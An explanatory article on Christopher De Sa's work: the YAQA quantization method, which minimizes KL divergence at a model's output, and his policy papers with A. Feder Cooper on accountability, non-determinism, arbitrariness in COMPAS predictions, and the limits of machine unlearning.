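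A later paper from another group, *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (Narita and Sato, 2026), examines why random signs help in models whose weights and activations (the values passed between layers) both have four bits. Some activation channels are large for almost every token. A fixed Hadamard transform can add several of them together and create a new large value, whereas random signs tend to make them cancel. With random signs, the paper's upper limit on the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of such channels, rather than to its square.

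### Measuring error at the model's output

These methods all measure a rounding error by its effect on the layer where it occurs. That is a poor proxy for its effect on the model's final output, because later layers may amplify one error and almost cancel another of the same size. In *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2026) presented YAQA ("Yet Another Quantization Algorithm"), which estimates the effect on the final output instead. That paper and another by Tseng and De Sa, *L³: Large Lookup Layers*, appeared at ICML 2026.

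YAQA aims for a low Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and compressed models, respectively, give to a possible next token x. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the compressed model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037.

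Perplexity can miss such differences because it depends only on the probability a model gives the token that actually comes next. Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained separately, have similar perplexities of 5.68 and 5.47. The KL divergence between them is 0.197, about five times what you would expect from the gap in perplexity.

To estimate the damage from a rounding error Δ in one layer, Tseng and colleagues use a second-order approximation:

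KL ≈ ½ΔᵀGΔ

Here Δ is written as one long list, and the Hessian G describes how the divergence curves as the weights change. The first-order term is zero because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the weights are unchanged.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, G would have about 280 trillion entries. YAQA approximates it with two matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, which have about 34 million entries in total. LDLQ is the special case in which every output matters equally and errors in different outputs do not interact. YAQA can also use interactions between errors. For example, if a later layer adds two outputs, YAQA can round up a weight for one output to offset a weight it rounded down for the other.

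To estimate the two matrices, the program runs the model on sample text and draws next tokens from the model's own predictions. It then works backward through the layers to find how sensitive the probabilities of those tokens are to each weight. Tseng and colleagues offer two versions:

- **Sketch A** treats the tokens in a passage as independent. This gives a steadier estimate from limited data but introduces some bias. It takes about 20 GPU-hours for a model with 10 billion weights.
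- **Sketch B** works with whole passages, which removes that bias but requires more data. It takes about 30 GPU-hours at full size and usually gives better results.

### What the end-to-end bound assumes

Tseng and colleagues describe their theorem as the first end-to-end error bound for a quantization algorithm. In outline, it is

ΔᵀGΔ ≤ ‖G‖ × (‖Δ‖²√(2 − 2c) + R)

The double bars denote overall size. R limits the rounding error as measured by the two small matrices, and is lower when they are incoherent. The cosine similarity c measures how well those matrices match G, with 1 meaning a perfect match in direction. The square root is 0.45 when c is 0.9 and still 0.14 when c is 0.99, so the bound is useful only when the match is very close.

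The theorem is "end-to-end" in the sense that it concerns error at the model's output, but it applies to compressing one layer while all the others keep their original weights. It bounds only the second-order estimate of the KL divergence, and that estimate is less reliable for large changes such as rounding to two bits. The proof also assumes a bound on the average squared error of each rounding step.

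Tseng and colleagues found that their matrices match G much better than LDLQ's do, but they reported only relative values of c, which are not enough to calculate the bound for a real model. They also call YAQA "provably better" than LDLQ, but their argument compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error in every case. The argument also requires the output matrix to have only a few important directions, which they observed in real models but did not prove.

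The experiments are stronger evidence for YAQA. The table shows the KL divergence of two Llama 3.1 Instruct models from their originals. Both methods used QTIP's set of allowed values and no further training. The YAQA results are for Sketch B.

| Model | Bits | LDLQ | YAQA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2 | 0.356 | 0.241 | 32% |
| 8B | 3 | 0.069 | 0.044 | 36% |
| 8B | 4 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 32% |
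| 70B | 2 | 0.497 | 0.335 | 33% |
| 70B | 3 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% |
| 70B | 4 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 33% |

The effect on test scores was smaller. At two bits, the 8B model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 62.5% with LDLQ and 64.3% with YAQA, compared with 69.8% for the original model. At four bits, both methods were within half a percentage point of the original. YAQA's advantage in KL divergence fell to roughly 10–20% when Tseng and colleagues added recovery finetuning, which briefly trains the remaining weights to compensate for those already rounded.

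They also compared YAQA with a four-bit version of Gemma 3 12B that Google had trained for low precision, using an estimated 100 times as much data as YAQA. YAQA's version had a lower KL divergence from the original model, but Google's scored 70.8% on the tests, slightly above the original's 70.2%. YAQA is therefore better for copying a model faithfully, though the most faithful copy may not score highest.

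## What has he argued with A. Feder Cooper about accountability, law and unlearning?

De Sa's policy papers with Cooper deal with errors that can harm a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car, or a defendant whom a model wrongly labels as likely to reoffend. None of these papers separates De Sa's views on AI safety or regulation from those of his co-authors.

### Cooper's doctorate

Cooper came to Cornell in 2018 after several years as a software engineer, with no research experience in computer science. De Sa, then a junior professor, chaired Cooper's doctoral committee, and the law professor James Grimmelmann was another close advisor. In the acknowledgements to the dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, dated June 2024, Cooper recalls wanting to combine machine learning, computer systems and law. De Sa advised picking two at most. Cooper chose machine learning and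 law, and three policy papers written with De Sa became chapters of the dissertation.

By the end of the doctorate, Cooper had co-founded the GenLaw Center, which studies generative AI and law. Cooper then became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research and was also affiliated with Stanford. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists Cooper as an assistant professor of computer science at Yale.

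### Speed as a matter for regulators

Engineers usually decide for themselves how much accuracy to give up for speed. In *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (2020), Cooper, Karen Levy and De Sa argued that regulators should see that choice and have a say in it. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021. Levy works on information science and law at Cornell.

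The law already makes choices of this kind. Statutes of limitations and speedy-trial rules sacrifice some fact-finding so that cases end. American agencies also differ in how they strike the balance. The Food and Drug Administration typically requires clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, which is slow but can catch harm early. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and relies mainly on recalls afterward.

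A self-driving car may have to make the same choice in a fraction of a second. Its sensors and nearby cars can provide conflicting information about the road, and resolving the conflict takes time. If a pedestrian is directly ahead, an extra half-second of checking could be catastrophic. If the obstacle is a pothole, the car may do better to slow down and work out how deep it is. Cooper and colleagues therefore describe the trade-off as a dial whose right setting depends on the situation.

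They also admit that current theory isn't enough to choose a safe setting. Research on systems that use out-of-date data shows that their results can still be correct, but doesn't guarantee that they will be, and a car needs that guarantee. The works they cite on this point include De Sa's 2018 paper with Alistarh and Konstantinov.

They propose that computer scientists build tools that expose the trade-off, for example by proving a limit on how far the computers in a system can disagree. Policymakers should then treat the trade-off as a "regulable decision point". They would decide before deployment how much risk to accept, and after an accident they would compare the system's behavior with what they had approved. Cooper and colleagues warn that otherwise injured people will have to prove a manufacturer's responsibility with far fewer resources than the manufacturer has.

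Their main example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors gave inconsistent readings for more than six seconds, and it hit her before they agreed. This is weak evidence for the proposed tools, because the paper describes the car as neither accurate nor fast, and investigators can see that six seconds is too long without a special tool. The tools would matter in closer cases, where investigators have to tell a bug from a deliberate choice. The paper also leaves specific rules to later work, so a regulator would still have to decide what to measure and where to set the limit.

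### One training program, many possible models

Legal writing on machine learning usually examines a single model's error rate or its decision about one person. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022), Cooper, Frankle and De Sa asked lawyers to consider all the models that the same training program could have produced.

They distinguish non-determinism from stochasticity. A process is non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and it is also stochastic if probability theory can describe the differences. Drawing training examples at random is stochastic. Other variation comes from hardware and software. For example, PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, saves time by choosing how to run calculations as it goes, and the resulting differences need not follow any known probabilities.

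Suppose a lender trains many models with one program and uses each one to score the same two loan applicants. Each applicant gets a range of scores. If the ranges overlap, some models will distinguish between the applicants and others won't, and there is no true credit score to show which models are right. Once the lender picks one model, the scores are fixed and look precise, but they depend partly on luck.

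Cooper and colleagues support this invented example with a 2021 experiment by Shangshu Qian and others, who trained models repeatedly with the same data, procedure and software random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Measures of fairness between groups still varied by up to 12.6%. In some cases, one model met American legal thresholds and another trained the same way did not.

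Cooper and colleagues then consider "code is law", a well-known idea in internet law that software regulates behavior much as legal rules do, by fixing what happens under given conditions. If this were true of machine learning code, they argue, the law would have to be as unpredictable as training is. But legal systems treat contradictory outcomes as failures and require officials to explain their decisions. Cooper and colleagues therefore conclude that such code is "lawless", borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Jack Balkin.

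This argument fits the training process better than the finished model. As Cooper and colleagues accept, a trained model gives the same output for the same input, so the people it scores face a fixed rule. But the lender may be unable to justify using this rule rather than another that the same program might have produced. Judges also differ from one another, but Cooper and colleagues reply that most legal outcomes are still predictable and that people can challenge the ones that are not. They do not explain how a court should use a range of possible outputs in a case about one actual decision.

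### How often retrained models disagree

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem. De Sa was one of nine authors, and the paper received an honorable mention for best student paper at AAAI 2024, a large AI conference.

In one demonstration, they used COMPAS, a set of criminal records that researchers use to test predictions of reoffending. They drew 100 random samples from the training records and trained a simple model on each. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend. For another person, the models split evenly, so the prediction would have depended on which model was picked.

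The paper's measure of agreement, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models make the same prediction about a person:

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other. With 100 models, a unanimous prediction scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.82, and an even split scores just under 0.5. The score does not measure accuracy, since all the models can agree and be wrong.

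The main experiments used 101 models for each of ten different divisions of the data into training and test records. On COMPAS, using random forests, about half of the people scored below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the prediction was essentially arbitrary. These proportions were almost the same across racial groups. On Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

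As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues combine the models' predictions by majority vote and give no prediction when agreement is too low. With the threshold at 0.75, the program abstains if 15 or more of the 101 models disagree with the majority. A second version replaces each model with a group of models whose combined vote counts as one, which makes the predictions steadier and reduces abstentions.

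On Old Adult, single models had an average error rate of about 17%. Simple voting had an error rate of about 8% on the people it classified, and would have had an error rate close to 40% on those it declined to classify.

Cooper and colleagues were surprised to find only small differences in error rates between groups across nearly all the tasks, even though they applied none of the usual fairness corrections. Researchers often call a model unfair if these rates differ. The table shows the gap between two groups in percentage points. A false negative is a positive case that the model misses, and a false positive is a false alarm.

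| Data and type of error | Average single model | Simple voting | Two-stage voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Adult, false negatives by sex | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, false negatives by ethnicity | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, false positives by race | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's statement that reducing arbitrariness leads to fairness. On the mortgage data, both kinds of voting widened the gap. The average gap on the mortgage and COMPAS data was small to begin with. Individual models on benchmarks such as COMPAS differed widely, however, so a researcher who tested only a few could find unfairness that would not appear in another few, which is a serious problem for earlier fairness research. Voting does have one practical advantage over the average in the first column, because it gives a lender or court an actual model with a dependable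 result.

Equal error rates do not make the recorded outcomes fair, and a model that abstains only leaves the decision to someone else. At the 0.75 threshold, random forests would give no prediction for almost half of the people in COMPAS. The experiments also vary only the training data. Cooper and colleagues had meant to study other sources of randomness, such as the order of examples, but changed their plans when they saw the fairness results.

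### Removing data and hiding it

Machine unlearning began as a response to privacy law, in particular the right to have personal data deleted under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, because that information is spread across the model's weights and no one can pick out the part that came from one record. After chatbots and image generators appeared, researchers also began to use "unlearning" for methods that stop a model from producing certain content.

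In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) argued that removal and output suppression are different goals, and that policymakers often expect one method to achieve both. They revised the paper in October 2025. The conference version (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It has 37 authors from universities, companies and civil society. Cooper and Katherine Lee led the project. De Sa, listed eighteenth, put his name to the joint position, but his own contribution is unclear.

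Retraining is the reference standard for removal. The company deletes the chosen records and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. The deleted records cannot affect the new model's weights, so their removal needs no further proof. However, retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive. Some cheaper methods organize the original training so that only part of it needs repeating, but they cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Others adjust the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining.

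Suppression limits what a model outputs. A developer can train the model further to avoid certain content, or add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Either way, the original data may still influence the model's weights.

Cooper and colleagues describe five mismatches between what policymakers want and what these methods do:

1. Suppression does not replace removal. If a law requires a company to take data out of a model, hiding that data from users may not be enough.
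2. Removal does not guarantee suppression. A model that never saw a certain phone number may still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.
3. A model is not the same as its outputs. Suppose a company removes one person's records and a user then types in that person's address and age. The model may combine these details with patterns from similar people and reveal something about the person's health.
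4. A model is not the same as the use people make of it. A harmless explanation of one chemical reaction could be the last piece that someone needs to make a poison.
5. Unlearning has side effects. Removing one set of facts can change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones.

### The Spider-Man example

Suppose a company wants to remove Spider-Man from an image generator, so it deletes every copyrighted picture of him that it can find and retrains the model. The new model may still be able to draw him if the training data includes photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween. The company could probably prevent this by also deleting those photographs, along with comic books and pictures of spiders, human figures and anything red and blue, but the model would then lose the ability to draw many other things.

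Similarly, the image model CommonCanvas can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, even though its training pictures all have Creative Commons licenses and include no unlicensed copyrighted images of him. It can do so because people had shared their own photographs of him from places such as Disney World. This is good evidence that deleting the obvious pictures of a character is not enough to stop a model from drawing it, but it does not show that a model could draw a character that appeared nowhere in its training data.

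If the company chooses suppression, it leaves the model alone and adds a filter. The filter has to recognize Spider-Man, so it was probably trained on pictures of him, and the system as a whole still contains the information. A broad filter will also block lawful parodies and other superheroes in similar colors, while a narrow one will let some infringing pictures through. Under American copyright law, infringement depends on whether two works are "substantially similar" in their expression and whether the use is fair. Courts struggle with these questions, which can't be reduced to a formula for a filter to apply.

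Retraining would not settle a lawsuit either. A company might retrain its model without an artist's work to show that it would have produced a similar picture anyway. But other copies of the work may remain in the data, and two models can differ even when their training data are identical, as the 2022 paper on non-determinism argued.

Cooper, De Sa and their colleagues take a similar position on AI safety. They were responding in part to a 2024 international scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which suggested that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making weapons. They agree that a developer can delete some dangerous data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but much other dangerous knowledge can be derived from harmless material. A model could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and deleting all of chemistry would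 go too far. A user can also put deleted information back by typing it into the prompt. In one case, researchers restored knowledge of biohazards that a model had unlearned by training it further on unrelated, benign text.

The paper does not reject unlearning altogether. It recommends testing each method against a specific law and judging companies by whether they took reasonable steps, since perfect results are unlikely.

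### Partial remedies and other designs

A method that falls short of full removal, such as suppression, may still satisfy a legal duty. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the European Union's highest court that Google should hide certain search results from users in the EU but did not necessarily have to erase the underlying data.

In *Forget Me Not?* (*Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, 2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad develop this reply for privacy law. They treat unlearning as a partial remedy, to be used alongside limits on data collection, other privacy techniques and outside oversight. Companies would use the more exact methods for legally significant deletion requests and lighter filters for everyday protection. Regulators would match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning for lesser violations to deletion of the whole model for serious ones.

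The article draws heavily on the unlearning paper. Hutson and colleagues cite its argument that deletion laws written with databases in mind conflict with how models generalize from their data, and its warning that removing information from a model's weights does not control what the model produces. They also thank three of the paper's authors, Cooper, Lee and Miranda Bogen, for guidance, so their endorsement is not entirely independent. The two works differ mainly in emphasis. Hutson and colleagues are more hopeful about unlearning as an enforcement tool, but they too warn against accepting an incomplete technical fix in place of real accountability.

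Another reply is to build models that make deletion easy. In *Updates*, a bulletin from his lab at Cornell, Yoav Artzi (2026) describes "limited memory" language models, which keep much of their knowledge in an external store instead of in their weights, and lists unlearning among the benefits. The first version was brittle and hard to scale, but the new one solves most of those problems. With 360 million weights, it predicts text better than a model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data, and it performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a test of factual questions.

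Artzi also points to MemSinks, a method from Aditi Raghunathan's lab that sets aside some of a model's weights as "sinks" and activates only a few of them for each training example. To unlearn an example, the developer switches off its sinks.

These designs challenge the claim that information cannot be deleted from a model the way it can from a database, because an external store is much closer to a database. But they have to be in place before training, so they do not help with the models that companies already run. The weights also still learn general patterns, and a user can still supply a deleted fact in the prompt.
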